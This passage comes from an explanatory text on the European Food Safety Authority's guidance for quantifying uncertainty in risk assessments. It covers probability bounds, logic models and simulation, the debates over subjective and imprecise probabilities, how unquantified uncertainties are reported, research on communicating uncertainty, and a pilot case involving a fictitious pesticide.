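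The 15% is an upper bound, not an estimate. When one input exceeds its threshold, the intake often still stays below 2 mg. For example, a concentration of 11 mg/kg combined with a consumption of 0.1 kg gives an intake of only 1.1 mg. If the two inputs are independent and the uncertainty about each follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), with equal spreads on that scale, the probability of exceeding 2 mg is about 2%. The 15% bound is still correct, but it is nearly eight times as high.

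#### The price of more inputs

The bound becomes less useful as the number of inputs grows. If each of ten inputs has a 5% probability of exceeding its threshold, the output has at most a 50% probability of exceeding the combined threshold. Assuming the inputs are independent lowers this bound only to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The bound is loose mainly because it treats the output as too high whenever any one input exceeds its threshold, even if the other nine are low enough to compensate.

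Assessors can lower the bound by choosing more extreme thresholds. If each of the ten has a 0.5% probability of exceeding its threshold, the bound falls to 5%. But the combined threshold then rises, perhaps to an intake so high that the result no longer helps the decision-makers. The experts also have to judge very small probabilities, for which they have the least evidence. Benford and colleagues allow assessors to try different thresholds, provided that each bound is a genuine judgement and none contradicts another.

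The simple method requires that increasing an input either always raises the output or always lowers it. If a higher value lowers the output, as a higher body weight lowers intake per kilogram, the experts judge the probability that the input is *below* a threshold.

Assessors can also use the method to examine "conservative" calculations, in which they replace uncertain inputs with cautious fixed values. For example, multiplying 10 mg/kg by 0.2 kg gives an intake of 2 mg a day, but does not show how cautious that figure is. If the assessors add the two probability judgements, they can state that the true intake has less than a 15% probability of exceeding 2 mg a day. Benford and colleagues recommend using the method more widely for this purpose, particularly when EFSA calibrates standard procedures.

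When the inputs vary from person to person, assessors have to add the proportions of cases above each percentile as well as the probabilities. Suppose the two judgements above concern the 95th percentiles of concentration and consumption. At most 5% of cases lie above each percentile, so at most 10% lie above at least one of them. The result therefore applies to the 90th percentile of intake, which has a probability of less than 15% of exceeding 2 mg. For a result about the 95th percentile of intake, the assessors could start with the 97.5th percentile of both inputs.

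The method's combined bound holds even if the dependencies between events are unknown, but it can be too low if the experts are over-confident. If they give two events probabilities of "less than 10%" and "less than 5%", the combined bound is 15%. If such events happen three times as often as the experts' limits imply, the correct bound is 45%.

### Combining yes/no questions

Some conclusions follow from the answers to a series of yes/no questions instead of a calculation. Benford and colleagues call this a *logic model*. The conclusion of an "or" model is yes if any answer is yes, while an "and" model requires every answer to be yes. Assessors can combine the two types into a tree of reasoning.

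Suppose a plant pest has a 10% probability of entering the EU in imported timber and a 5% probability of entering in potted plants. This is an "or" model with the same arithmetic as the intake example. The probability of entry is 14.5% if the two routes are independent. Without that assumption, it lies between 10%, if the pest never enters in plants without also entering in timber, and 15%, if it never uses both routes.

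An "and" model is much more sensitive to dependence. Suppose the pest becomes established only if border inspectors miss it and field surveyors later miss it too, and each group has a 10% probability of doing so. If the two failures are independent, the probability of both is 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. But if the pest is hard to see, both groups may miss it for the same reason. The probability is 10% if they always fail together and zero if they never do. Assuming independence could make the assessors underestimate the risk by a factor of ten, whereas for the "or" model it made a difference of half a percentage point.

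Approximate probability ranges widen quickly in an "and" model, where a conclusion holds only if every step does. If a conclusion needs three independent steps and each is "likely (66–90%)", its probability is between 0.66³ and 0.90³, or about 29% to 73%. A panel that reasons in words could easily call the conclusion likely because each step is likely.

### When a simulation is worth it

Assessors who need a narrower result can describe each input with a complete probability distribution and run a *Monte Carlo simulation*. The computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the output, and repeats this thousands of times. If the intake exceeds 2 mg in 2% of the runs, the estimated probability is 2%.

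This version works when the model does not include variability. If it does, assessors need a two-dimensional simulation, with one loop inside another. The outer loop draws possible values for the unknown facts, such as the average concentration and its spread between sacks. For each set of values, the inner loop simulates many individual toddlers and calculates the 95th percentile of their intake. The spread of these percentiles across the outer loop shows how uncertain the 95th percentile is. Assessors generally need this simulation when several inputs vary and decision-makers want a full distribution for one particular percentile, because the percentiles of the inputs alone do not determine the percentile of the output.

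A simulation requires the assessors to specify every distribution and every dependence, and these choices can greatly change the result. Suppose the ten inputs all have lognormal distributions with equal spreads. If they are independent, the probability of exceeding the combined threshold is about one in ten million. If they all rise and fall together, it is 5%. The 50% bound is loose, but it is valid in both cases. An assessor who assumed independence without good evidence could understate the risk by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

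For models with several variable inputs, Benford and colleagues recommend starting with probability bounds and moving to distributions if the result is not informative enough for the decision. The extra work makes sense if the assessors also have data, or well-founded judgements, about the distributions and dependencies. If a bound of 15% is already low enough for the decision-makers, a simulation that reduces it to 2% adds little. Some models, such as those of how a disease spreads through a herd, represent chance events directly and usually need simulation from the start.

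Assessors can also mix the methods. If they have good data for only one part of the model, they can simulate that part, derive a probability bound from the result and combine it with bounds set by judgement for the rest.

### Three routes to overall uncertainty

A calculation nearly always leaves out some of the uncertainties on the assessors' list. For instance, it cannot include doubts about its own structure, and the assessors may have set minor uncertainties aside earlier. The guidance describes three ways to reach a probability that accounts for these additional uncertainties.

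The quickest method is a single collective judgement. In the toddler assessment, the experts would review the whole list of uncertainties, discuss it and choose a range, perhaps 10–33%, for the probability that the 95th percentile of intake exceeds 0.5 micrograms per kilogram. This method is the least reliable for a complex question.

Assessors taking the second route calculate a probability first and then adjust it by judgement. Suppose they judge that, for a child at the 95th percentile, there is a probability below 10% that rice contributes more than 0.38 micrograms, below 2% that spices contribute more than 0.02, and below 5% that other food contributes more than 0.10. The thresholds add up to 0.50 and the probabilities to 17%, so the probability of exceeding the limit is less than 17%. But the model leaves out fruit juice, and the families in the survey may not be typical, so the assessors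 might raise the figure to "less than 30%".

Experts may be prone to *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. Those who have just calculated 17% may settle on 20% even though the factors left out of the calculation would justify 40%. Benford and colleagues advise assessors to make a first adjustment, discuss what could make a larger one necessary, revise the figure if appropriate and record their reasons. This should help, but it depends on the experts challenging a result that they have spent months producing, which will be harder the more elaborate the calculation is.

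On the third route, assessors quantify the additional uncertainties separately and combine them with the earlier result by calculation. For example, they might estimate the ratio of true to modelled intake. Suppose the probability that the modelled intake exceeds 0.45 is below 22%, and the probability that the true intake is more than 1.1 times the modelled one is below 10%. Since 0.45 × 1.1 is 0.495, the probability that the true intake exceeds 0.5 is below 22% + 10% = 32%.

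The experts still have to judge the ratio, but they don't have to guess how it changes another probability, so anchoring is less of a problem. The ratio also addresses the common complaint that nobody can give a probability that a model is correct. No model is entirely correct, as Benford and colleagues point out, so it is more useful to estimate how far a model's result might be from the true value. Assessors can do this without listing every other model they could have used.

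Even the third route may end in a judgement. After the final calculation, assessors have to consider whether they chose a suitable model for combining the two parts, especially if the parts may depend on each other. If they have doubts, they adjust the result by judgement, which again risks anchoring.

### Objections to subjective probabilities

Benford and colleagues list 26 objections to quantifying uncertainty, collected from the consultation, the trial and the literature, and briefly answer each one.

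One reply to the complaint that subjective judgements are unscientific is that scientists already use them when they choose a model, decide which studies are reliable or extrapolate from one population to another. Sahlin and Troffaes add that scientists should admit subjectivity wherever it occurs, and that a more transparent analysis will make it easier to see. These replies show that banning subjective probabilities would not make an assessment objective, but the accuracy of those probabilities still depends on how well calibrated the experts are.

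Löfstedt and Bouder doubted that new ways of quantifying uncertainty would help much, because biases would distort the analysis. Sahlin and Troffaes answered that the methods in EFSA's draft were well established and included qualitative ones. Their answer doesn't really address the point about bias. A better answer is that the same biases affect experts who write "low concern", and that a number at least gives colleagues something definite to dispute.

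Some assessors objected that they had too little data. Benford and colleagues accept that experts with no relevant evidence can't give a probability, but argue that those experts can't draw a scientific conclusion in words either. Experts with a little evidence can give a wide range of probabilities. This seems right for any panel that publishes a conclusion, since saying "exposure is unlikely to exceed the limit" needs just as much evidence as giving a 10–33% probability that it will.

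The committee's answer to the objection about false precision is weaker. It advises experts to adjust any numbers they find too precise, for example by giving a range. That helps the experts, but the objection also concerns readers, who may treat "10–33%" as a measured result. The supporting opinion acknowledges in its chapter on communication that numbers can give an exaggerated impression of accuracy.

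A more philosophical worry is infinite regress. If the experts are uncertain about a probability of 20%, they seem to need a second probability for how good the first one is, then a third for the second, and so on. Under the guidance, the experts include this doubt in the original judgement. They widen the range or discuss again whether the figure needs changing, and stop when it fairly represents what they can say. This ends the regress in practice, but it relies on the experts to recognise how unsure they should be, which over-confident people do badly.

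#### The case for imprecise probability

Some theorists go further and argue that a person may have no exact probability, however long she thinks. For example, suppose one coin has been tossed thousands of times and landed heads half the time, while another coin is bent and has never been tossed. A traditional Bayesian with no reason to favour either side may give heads a probability of 50% for both coins. That number does not show that she knows a great deal about the first coin and almost nothing about the second.

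The statistician Peter Walley developed an alternative by extending de Finetti's contracts. A person has a highest price at which she would buy the contract and a lowest price at which she would sell it, and the two may differ. If she would buy a contract that pays a euro if the event happens for up to 10 cents, but wouldn't sell it for less than 30 cents, her probability runs from 10% to 30%. Her two prices would be close together for the well-tested coin and far apart for the bent one.

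Benford and colleagues allow for both views. A range can mean that the experts stopped before working out an exact figure, which a traditional Bayesian can accept, or that the evidence does not support anything narrower, which only a follower of Walley would accept. The rules for calculating with ranges are the same in either case, and probability bounds analysis is valid under both. The committee regards more general calculations with imprecise probabilities as attractive but difficult, and notes that they are not yet widely used.

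In the abstracts that BfR published, Scott Ferson of the University of Liverpool goes further, arguing that risk assessors should not merge lack of knowledge and variability into a single probability, because the human brain processes the two separately and ordinary probability theory is too precise a standard for human reasoning. The neurological part of this argument is speculative. EFSA's assessors already keep the two partly separate, since they describe variability with percentiles and use probability for their uncertainty about those percentiles. But the guidance also allows experts to express their lack of knowledge as one exact probability, which Ferson would consider misleading.

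Imprecise probabilities have a drawback too, because they can leave decision-makers without a recommendation. If a ban is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 20%, an exact answer of 30% supports a ban, but a range of 5–60% doesn't show whether to impose one. Advocates of ranges can fairly respond that anyone who gives the exact figure is claiming knowledge that nobody has. Since EFSA advises and does not decide, reporting the range seems the more honest choice for it, even though this makes the decision harder.

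Other critics reject the use of probability for some kinds of uncertainty. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot. Zora Kovacic of the University of Bergen draws a similar distinction in BfR's abstracts. She adds that relying on probability alone may be unwise in matters of public safety, such as carcinogenic substances, even where it is technically possible to calculate one. Benford and colleagues reply that Knight himself accepted "subjective probability" as a name for what he called uncertainty. They also reject a claim they attribute to the policy researcher Andy Stirling, that nobody can give a probability without knowing all the possible outcomes. Experts can judge how likely a pest is to arrive in the EU without listing everything that might happen instead, though they may underestimate the probability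 of the alternatives if they group them together.

The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because the committee accepts that experts sometimes cannot quantify an uncertainty even when the question is well defined. In those cases, assessors leave the uncertainty out of the probability and describe it separately.

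## Reporting the result and what could not be quantified

An uncertainty that assessors leave out of their probability may still make their conclusion wrong. Decision-makers need to know about it, and Benford and colleagues set strict rules for how assessors may describe it.

### Why assessors may not call it "minor"

Suppose the panel gives a 20% probability that the 95th percentile of toddlers' intake exceeds the limit of 0.5 micrograms per kilogram. It then learns that rice may contain some of the contaminant in a chemically bound form. The standard laboratory test misses this form, but the body releases the contaminant from it during digestion. Nobody has measured how much of the bound form rice contains. The experts feel unable to include it in their probability, so they write, "We could not quantify the bound contaminant, but its contribution is probably minor."

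Benford and colleagues don't allow this sentence. If the experts cannot include the bound contaminant even approximately, they cannot say how far it might change the conclusion, so they have no basis for calling it minor. If they have a basis, they know something about its size and must revise the probability to account for it. The same applies to "negligible", "large", "likely", "unlikely" and any other word that implies a judgement about size or probability.

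The argument works for the phrases that matter most to a decision-maker. Anyone who says a factor is "unlikely to change the conclusion" must think the probability that it will is below 50%. "Minor" must first be compared with the limit. The panel's best estimate of the 95th percentile is 0.40, so bound contaminant would have to raise that figure by a quarter to reach the limit. An expert who calls the contribution minor presumably thinks it is smaller than that, and her colleagues can ask how sure she is.

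The inference fails in a few cases. An expert may know how two uncertainties compare without knowing the size of either. If she is confident that rice contains less of the bound form than maize, but nobody has measured it in maize, then "minor" means only "smaller than in maize" and puts no limit on the effect. She may also use "large" to describe the effect of the worst case without having a view on how likely that case is. For example, "If rice contains as much bound contaminant as free contaminant, intake from rice would double" doesn't imply any probability. Statements like this are still worth keeping. A break-even figure, such as the extra 25% needed to reach the limit here, would help decision-makers without requiring the experts to claim more than they know.

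The rule is also easy to evade. A panel that would rather not give a number can delete "probably minor" and leave a neutral description. This complies with the rule but tells decision-makers less than the experts know. The main protection is the duty to explain each omission, which lets readers judge whether the reason is convincing.

### What the probability is conditional on

The panel's 20% now depends on an assumption about bound contaminant, and Benford and colleagues call such a result *conditional*. Assessors have to choose the assumption and state it. If they say nothing, they will usually have assumed, without noticing, that the uncertainty has no effect. The panel should therefore report a 20% probability of exceeding the limit, assuming food contains no bound contaminant. In the supporting opinion, Benford and colleagues say assessors should also make clear that the likelihood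 of other conditions and outcomes is unknown.

A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Let E be the event that intake exceeds the limit, and A the assumption. Then

> P(E) = P(E if A is true) × P(A) + P(E if A is false) × P(not A).

The panel has supplied only one of these numbers, the 20% for E if A is true. If it has no idea what happens when A is false, the overall probability depends on what it can say about A:

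| What the experts can say about the assumption | Probability that intake exceeds the limit |
|---|---|
| At least 90% probable | 18–28% |
| At least 50% probable | 10–60% |
| Nothing | 0–100% |

In the last case, the conditional figure puts no limit on the overall probability. A decision-maker who acts on the "20%" has adopted the assumption, perhaps without meaning to. But even a rough judgement about the assumption narrows the range considerably. This supports the committee's advice that assessors should first try to quantify all the identified uncertainties together, to find out which ones they can't include.

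Knowing the direction of the effect also helps. Bound contaminant can only add to intake, so the overall probability is at least 20% in all three cases, provided its presence would not change the panel's view of the rest of the diet. This is awkward for the guidance, because assessors are supposed to describe how an unquantified uncertainty affects the assessment but not by how much, and the direction alone limits the probability. By the committee's own reasoning, the panel should report "at least 20%".

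### Correcting the entry

Benford and colleagues want assessors to cover six points for each unquantified uncertainty. A corrected entry for the bound contaminant could read as follows.

| What assessors must state | Entry |
|---|---|
| Where the uncertainty arises | The estimated concentrations in rice, and therefore the estimate of intake |
| Its cause | The standard laboratory test does not detect the bound form |
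| How it affects the assessment, but not how much | Any bound contaminant would add to the intake of toddlers who eat rice |
| Why it is difficult to quantify | No laboratory has measured the bound form in any food, and the experts know of no similar chemical that would serve as a guide |
| What the assessors assumed | Food contains no bound contaminant |
| What would reduce it or make it quantifiable | A laboratory test that releases the bound form, starting with the rice samples already in storage |

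The original sentence named the problem but covered none of the rest. The last row is probably the most useful to decision-makers, because it describes something they can pay for.

If the experts have good grounds for "minor", they need a different correction. Suppose that in several related chemicals, the bound form has rarely amounted to more than a tenth of the free form. The panel might then judge that the probability of bound contaminant adding more than 10% to intake is less than 5%. Adding this, as before, to the 22% upper limit on the probability that modelled intake exceeds 0.45 gives a probability below 27% that the total exceeds 0.5. Since this probability now accounts for the bound contaminant, the panel can remove it from the list of unquantified uncertainties.

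The full entries belong in the body of the assessment, but the executive summary must give the quantitative result in the simplest possible terms and briefly describe what that result leaves out. Assessors must also check that the conclusion is compatible with the uncertainty analysis. If the analysis lists an untested assumption and the conclusion makes an unqualified claim that depends on it, they must review both the analysis and the conclusion.

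### Unknown unknowns

Benford and colleagues accept that an uncertainty analysis covers only what the assessors can identify, and that every assessment depends on their expertise and the science available. Since this is true of all scientific work, they see no need to repeat it in each report. EFSA's main precaution against missing an uncertainty is its procedure for selecting experts.

Leaving out the standard caveat is sensible, because readers would soon skip it. But assessors can allow for surprises without knowing what they will be. If new evidence had overturned one in twenty of a panel's similar conclusions within ten years, the panel would have good reason to hesitate before claiming 99% certainty about the next one. This kind of allowance requires a record of what happened to earlier conclusions on similar questions, which doesn't exist for a new kind of hazard.

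### Verdicts without probabilities

Some laws require the conclusion to be a term such as "safe", "no concern" or "sufficient evidence", or a plain yes or no, instead of a probability. EU food law also often refers to the need to "ensure" protection, although no assessment can provide complete certainty.

Benford and colleagues resolve this with *practical certainty*, a probability close enough to 0% or 100% that decision-makers agree to treat the answer as settled. Decision-makers set the level or agree it with the assessors, because it depends on how much risk of error is acceptable. Both sides must also agree on what the verdict means. The assessors can then write "safe" without making a management judgement. The conclusion and summary need no numbers, but the justification must appear somewhere, such as in an annex.

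Suppose the Commission and a panel agree that a food additive is "safe" if the 95th percentile of intake stays below a certain limit, and that 95% probability counts as practical certainty. If the panel's probability that the additive is safe is 97%, it reports that the additive is safe, but if it is 90%, the panel reports that it cannot conclude. In an ordinary opinion the panel would have reported the 90%, and a decision-maker could have weighed it against the additive's benefits. With only the verdict, she sees "cannot conclude" whether the probability is 90% or 40%, unless she looks up the details.

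If a well-calibrated panel's probability is exactly 95% each time it gives a verdict of "safe", about one in twenty of those verdicts will be wrong. The Commission accepted that error rate when it agreed to the threshold, but someone who reads only the verdict won't know about it.

It is better to agree on the threshold before the panel reaches its result. If the panel has already arrived at 93%, everyone involved can see that a threshold of 90% would produce a verdict of "safe" and 95% would not. When decision-makers can't agree on a level beforehand, assessors can report results for several levels of certainty and leave the choice until later, unless the law requires the assessors to give a single verdict.

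A standardised assessment with no non-standard uncertainties needs no calculation to justify practical certainty. Its conclusion is then only as reliable as the calibration of the procedure, and many older procedures have not been calibrated.

Unquantified uncertainties are hard to reconcile with a verdict given without qualifications. A panel may be 97% certain that intake is below the limit if it assumes that food contains no bound contaminant, but that figure does not apply without the assumption. To reach a verdict, the panel would have to include the bound form in its probability or persuade the decision-makers to accept the assumption as part of what they mean by "safe".

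Assessors who can't quantify the uncertainty about the answer at all must report the probability as unknown, even when the law does not require a verdict. They must not use words such as "likely" or "unlikely", which would suggest they know more than they do.

### What readers prefer

These rules depend on readers being able to use a probability presented with a list of assumptions. While writing the guidance, the committee found that published studies reached different conclusions about how best to communicate scientific uncertainty, and that there was little evidence about non-technical readers. EFSA therefore commissioned more research.

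In *Clear Communications and Uncertainty*, Etienne and colleagues report an exploratory study from 2016. They used questionnaires and focus groups with representatives of five groups: political decision-makers, technical decision-makers, industry, non-governmental organisations and the informed public. The researchers prepared a simplified summary of an EFSA opinion and several statements about its uncertainty. They wanted to know whether people understood the statements, how the statements affected their view of the risk and their confidence in EFSA, and which information they found useful. The results gave EFSA some ideas to test, but the researchers warned that larger samples were needed to find out whether the results applied more widely.

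EFSA followed this with an online survey, which ran from 23 February to 15 March 2017 and drew 1,913 responses from across the EU in six languages. Respondents compared verbal with numerical expressions, exact with approximate probabilities, and positive with negative framings. Nearly all were positive about receiving information on uncertainty. About as many respondents found verbal expressions more helpful as found numerical ones more helpful, and there was some preference for positive framing. Preferences differed moderately between languages and professions, but the survey's method did not allow EFSA to explain why. EFSA concluded that communicators should offer both words and numbers, since every group included people who preferred each.

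The survey is better evidence about what people like than about what they understand. People who choose to answer a food agency's questions about uncertainty are probably more interested in the subject than most. Löfstedt and Bouder (2017) argue in *Evidence based uncertainty analysis* that people asked in a survey if they want more information about uncertainty will generally say yes because they don't want to seem ignorant. The preference for positive framing is not a very good guide either, because readers may find it more comforting.

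*Uncertainty analysis* (Löfstedt, McLoughlin and Osman, 2017) reports a pilot study of whether members of the European public want to know more or less about the uncertainties behind a scientific opinion. A pilot study can't settle this for Europe as a whole. In a commentary, *The problems of increasing transparency on uncertainty*, Osman, Heath and Löfstedt (2017) wrote that there was still no measure of the public's appetite for uncertainty analyses.

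### The communication guidance of 2019

EFSA used its two studies, along with published research, to write a companion to the 2018 guidance. It announced the companion in *Communicating scientific uncertainty*, noting that social scientists had helped to develop one of its official publications for the first time.

Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, distinguish eight forms that the result of an uncertainty analysis can take:

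- an unqualified conclusion
- a description of a source of uncertainty
- a verbal description of the direction or size of an uncertainty
- an inconclusive assessment
- an exact probability
- an approximate probability
- a probability distribution
- a two-dimensional distribution, which shows variability and uncertainty separately

They give advice on these forms for readers at three levels, which they call entry, informed and technical. Communicators write for the first two, for example in news stories, while assessors write for technical readers in the opinion itself. EFSA publishes over 500 assessments and reports a year but produces supporting material, such as press releases or videos, for only about a tenth of them, so most opinions have only a technical version.

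The evidence behind the advice is uneven. The academic papers that the working group selected covered six of the eight forms, leaving out unqualified conclusions and inconclusive assessments, the two possible results when the law requires a bare verdict. The group had to rely on other sources and its own reasoning for those two. Hart and colleagues say the field is still under-researched, and they call for studies of how to explain subjective probabilities to lay people and whether different formats lead to different decisions. They also want the studies to test decision-makers, since how assessors present an uncertainty may affect what decision-makers decide.

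### Should EFSA publish its uncertainty?

Löfstedt and Bouder worried that EFSA's openness could damage its authority. They based their article partly on 51 interviews with policy-makers and regulators in four national governments, the European Commission and various European agencies. (The drug company Merck was among the funders of the research, alongside Dutch and Swedish public bodies.)

Some of their best evidence comes from studies by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic in the 1990s. Many respondents simply wanted to know whether a substance was safe. When the agency discussed uncertainty, some questioned its competence and others thought it was being dishonest. In one sample, 65% said that if scientists disagreed about certain environmental health issues, they would assume the worst was true, just in case. Miles and Frewer found in 2003 that hazards people can't control, such as pesticides,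 may seem more serious to them when authorities admit uncertainty. In research on medicines, more than half of the people interviewed in some countries, notably Germany and Spain, said they would stop taking a medicine if a website listed it as possibly risky, even though regulators advise against stopping.

These studies show that information about uncertainty can worry people, but they do not show that the worry is mistaken. If experts are unsure whether a pesticide is harmful, a reader who considers it riskier after learning this may have understood them correctly. The research on medicines is more troubling, because patients can harm themselves by stopping treatment.

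But Löfstedt and Bouder also think the British agriculture ministry would probably have lost less trust during the BSE crisis if policy-makers had been more open about the uncertain link between mad cow disease and its human form. In *Public preferences for informed choice under conditions of risk uncertainty* (2002), Frewer, Miles and Brennan found that people wanted to hear about uncertainty over food risks as soon as somebody identified it. People tolerated scientific uncertainty more readily than uncertainty due to government inaction, and the researchers recommended telling the public what was being done to reduce the uncertainty. EFSA's assessors already have to provide much of that information in the last of the six points for each unquantified uncertainty.

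Löfstedt and Bouder also expect campaigners to use EFSA's uncertainty analyses to argue for the policies they want in disputes over genetically modified crops and pesticides. Opponents of climate policy have cited scientific uncertainty to delay regulation, and campaigners against endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones, have cited it to demand a ban. Löfstedt and Bouder fear that this would push regulators from judging risks towards acting on hazards alone, in the name of the precautionary principle. EFSA's committee had already answered that applying the principle is a matter for decision-makers, who would do it better if they knew how uncertain the science was.

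Osman and colleagues doubt that information about uncertainty is accurate enough to be worth publishing. They argue that scientists have reasons to play down uncertainty in their own work, and that there is no benchmark for checking their judgements. Policy-makers may then distort the information further by presenting an uncertain finding to the public as certain. Osman and colleagues compare publishing this information with freedom-of-information laws. In several countries, few people have made requests under these laws, and the laws have not increased trust in government. In *Making a meal out of uncertainty* (2021), Osman urged caution about publishing uncertainties and about extending EFSA's procedure to other European agencies.

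Sahlin and Troffaes replied to Löfstedt and Bouder that analysing uncertainty and communicating it are separate activities. Assessors have to describe the uncertainty before anyone can decide how much of it to communicate, and to whom. Communication between assessors and decision-makers also raises different issues from communication with the public. They accepted that fear of overusing the precautionary principle is legitimate, but argued that it does not justify keeping decision-makers ignorant of how weak the evidence is. People may like leaders who sound certain, but they would hardly agree to those leaders being denied information that affects the public's safety. The two sides are closer on public communication than they seem, since Sahlin and Troffaes strongly supported testing messages before releasing them.

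Their argument is convincing when applied to decision-makers, but it helps less with the public, because EFSA publishes its opinions, and companies and campaigners can read whatever a panel tells the Commission. EFSA could avoid this only by giving decision-makers a confidential version, which would defeat the purpose of a transparent assessment and look much worse if it leaked.

Osman and colleagues suggest that if regulators set a limit on the uncertainty they accept, they should state it. This would be useful whichever side is right. Where an assessment gives only a verdict, it would mean publishing the threshold for practical certainty. A consumer who knew that "safe" meant at least 95% certain would learn more from that figure than from a long annex on the sources of uncertainty.

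In November 2021, EFSA held a training workshop on uncertainty with DG SANTE, the Commission department responsible for health and food safety. *Degree of certainty in scientific advice* (Sahlin, Hart and Zilliacus, 2022) reports that 76 people took part, including 28 from DG SANTE and 22 risk managers from national institutions. Over two half-days, they discussed how uncertainty affects decisions and then how to communicate it. The organisers wanted to improve the information EFSA provides and to help risk managers interpret and use it. Almost four years after the guidance appeared, EFSA and the Commission still thought that professional readers needed help with the results it produced.

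The participants worked in separate groups on chemical contaminants, biological hazards, plant health, and animal health and welfare. The programme did not include regulated products. Companies seek authorisation for these products, and decision-makers often need an unqualified answer about them.

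## How EFSA's panels have applied the guidance, and what it cost them

The 2021 workshop did not cover regulated products, but EFSA had tested the draft guidance on some of them in its 2016–2017 trial. The trial also produced some evidence of how much work an uncertainty analysis takes.

### The trial of 2016–2017

Ten panels tested the draft guidance on thirteen case studies between April 2016 and May 2017. Towards the end of the trial, EFSA surveyed the working groups that had done the analyses. In June 2017 it invited 72 assessors and decision-makers, including DG SANTE officials involved in the cases, to a two-day workshop. According to EFSA's *Minutes of the 34th meeting of the Working Group on Uncertainty* (2018), which also cover the group's earlier meetings, the people who wrote the guidance prepared a table comparing the cases at each step of the analysis. They also wrote separate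 discussion questions for assessors and decision-makers.

In the survey, 71% of respondents agreed that applying the guidance had improved transparency about uncertainty, another 8% strongly agreed, and only 8% disagreed (Verhagen, Merten and Robinson 2018, in the slides *EFSA's guidance on Uncertainty in scientific risk assessment*). This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the respondents were judging their own work and a more transparent opinion does not necessarily lead to a better decision.

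The panels' chairs gave the Scientific Committee their reactions in July 2017, according to EFSA's *Minutes of the 84th Plenary meeting* (2017). The plant health panel had contributed four case studies, and its chair said the results were good. The chair of the animal health and welfare panel was enthusiastic about the support his panel had received with two opinions, on avian influenza and the killing of pregnant animals, and wanted similar help with other guidance documents. The chair of the biological hazards panel found the workshop useful but asked for training tailored to each panel.

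The vice-chair of the GMO panel said its members sometimes had difficulty applying the Scientific Committee's general guidance documents in their scientific opinions. Tony Hardy, who chaired the committee, noted the comment but repeated that transparency and harmonisation were important.

That reply didn't really address the problem, because the uncertainty guidance was one of many documents the panels had to follow. Hardy (2018) mentions in *Recent activities of EFSA's Scientific Committee* that an earlier EFSA review covered 23 general guidance documents. Two more, on weighing evidence and on biological relevance, came out a few months before the uncertainty guidance. Each document may be reasonable by itself, but together they can take up a lot of a panel's time.

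### Time, training and specialist help

The trial showed that analysing uncertainty was challenging and required additional time and resources. EFSA's survey covered how much more was needed, but the slides by Verhagen and colleagues give no figure for the extra hours or days. Other records from the trial give a partial idea.

EFSA ran three courses on the draft guidance in April and May 2016. Wipfler, Brock and colleagues (2017) report in *Specialised training courses on certain aspects of food safety risk assessment* that 83 people took part and that each course had four sessions of four hours. This comes to about 1,300 hours, or 166 eight-hour days, not counting the reading the tutors recommended beforehand. The workshop took another 144 working days if all 72 participants attended both days. EFSA's assessors and decision-makers therefore spent roughly 300 working days learning the method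 and comparing results, on top of the time they spent on the thirteen analyses.

Participants brought assessments from their own panels to the courses, and EFSA used their feedback to improve the draft. Participants rated the courses as very good. The two tutors, Andy Hart and Peter Craig, also helped write the guidance, and EFSA amended the training contract to pay for more of Craig's help. Most organisations that adopt the procedure could not expect its authors to teach it.

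Some of this effort was needed only once, since an assessor who has learned to combine probability bounds does not need to learn it again. But EFSA regularly renews its panels' membership. A renewal was due in 2018, shortly before the final guidance took effect, so EFSA had to train new members while some people who had attended the first courses were probably leaving.

The panel responsible for food contact materials, such as packaging, was slow to finish its case. *EFSA working group on FCMs* (Food Packaging Forum, 2017) reported that a subgroup discussed drafts of the analysis in December 2016 and decided that it needed more discussion. In May 2017 the subgroup was still agreeing on changes to the wording, according to a later report from the Forum. The work therefore lasted more than four months, though the subgroup may have spent only a few days on it.

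At least one complaint about time concerned Prometheus, a separate EFSA project on the use of evidence, rather than uncertainty analysis. The contaminants panel, which was testing Prometheus, reported in July 2017 that checking a large number of toxicology papers for bias was taking longer than expected. The two projects overlap, however, because under the uncertainty guidance assessors should also appraise their studies critically. If a panel already does this, much of its list of uncertainties is ready. Otherwise, it may blame the uncertainty guidance for work it should have been doing anyway.

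The short guidance that followed the workshop had no complete worked example. The examples in the supporting opinion all concern melamine, an industrial chemical on which EFSA had published a statement in 2008. Benford and colleagues say they produced these examples before writing the short guidance, so the examples do not show how to apply it. They refer readers to future EFSA opinions instead. EFSA's multimedia tutorial, released in August 2023, gives access to opinions that have applied the guidance.

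### A fictitious pesticide

The trial's pesticide case comes closest to the situation of a company seeking approval for a product. *Pilot study on uncertainty analysis in EFSA Reasoned Opinions* (Pedersen, 2017) describes an imaginary application for new maximum residue levels, the legal limits on how much of a pesticide may remain in food. The company wanted farmers to be able to use its product on potatoes, tomatoes and cauliflower. EFSA used a fictitious pesticide, MAS, to keep the exercise separate from real authorisations. It paid the Dutch pesticide authority to invent the applicant's data and write the evaluation that a member state would normally send to EFSA.

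For each use, Pedersen had to determine whether a person who ate a large portion could exceed the *acute reference dose*, the amount considered safe to take in within a day. For MAS this was 0.045 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Pedersen also had to determine whether long-term intake could exceed the *acceptable daily intake*, the amount considered safe every day for a lifetime, which was 0.0011 milligrams per kilogram.

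EFSA has a standard procedure for calculating both intakes, so Pedersen analysed only the non-standard uncertainties. The most important of these concerned stored potatoes, in which part of the MAS turns into ATO, which is about as toxic. Inspectors would measure only MAS, so assessors multiply the measured residue by a conversion factor to include ATO. They had derived this factor from a metabolism study and were not sure about it.

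For each uncertainty, Pedersen calculated how far the uncertain value would have to change before intake exceeded the safe dose, then judged how likely a change of that size was. The results for short-term intake are as follows.

| Crop | Calculated intake, as a share of the acute reference dose | Probability that intake exceeds the dose | Recommended limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potatoes | 98.4% | 33–66% | 0.50 mg/kg |
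| Cauliflower | 104.3% | 1–10%, allowing for cooking | None until decision-makers have considered it further |
| Tomatoes | 36.2% | None stated; uncertainty judged immaterial | 0.50 mg/kg |

The potatoes passed the standard test and the cauliflower failed it, even though Pedersen considered the potatoes at least three times as likely to exceed the safe dose. Intake from the potatoes would reach the safe dose if the estimated conversion factor were only 1.6% too low. The true factor is about as likely to be slightly higher than the estimate as slightly lower, so a 33–66% probability of exceeding the dose makes sense.

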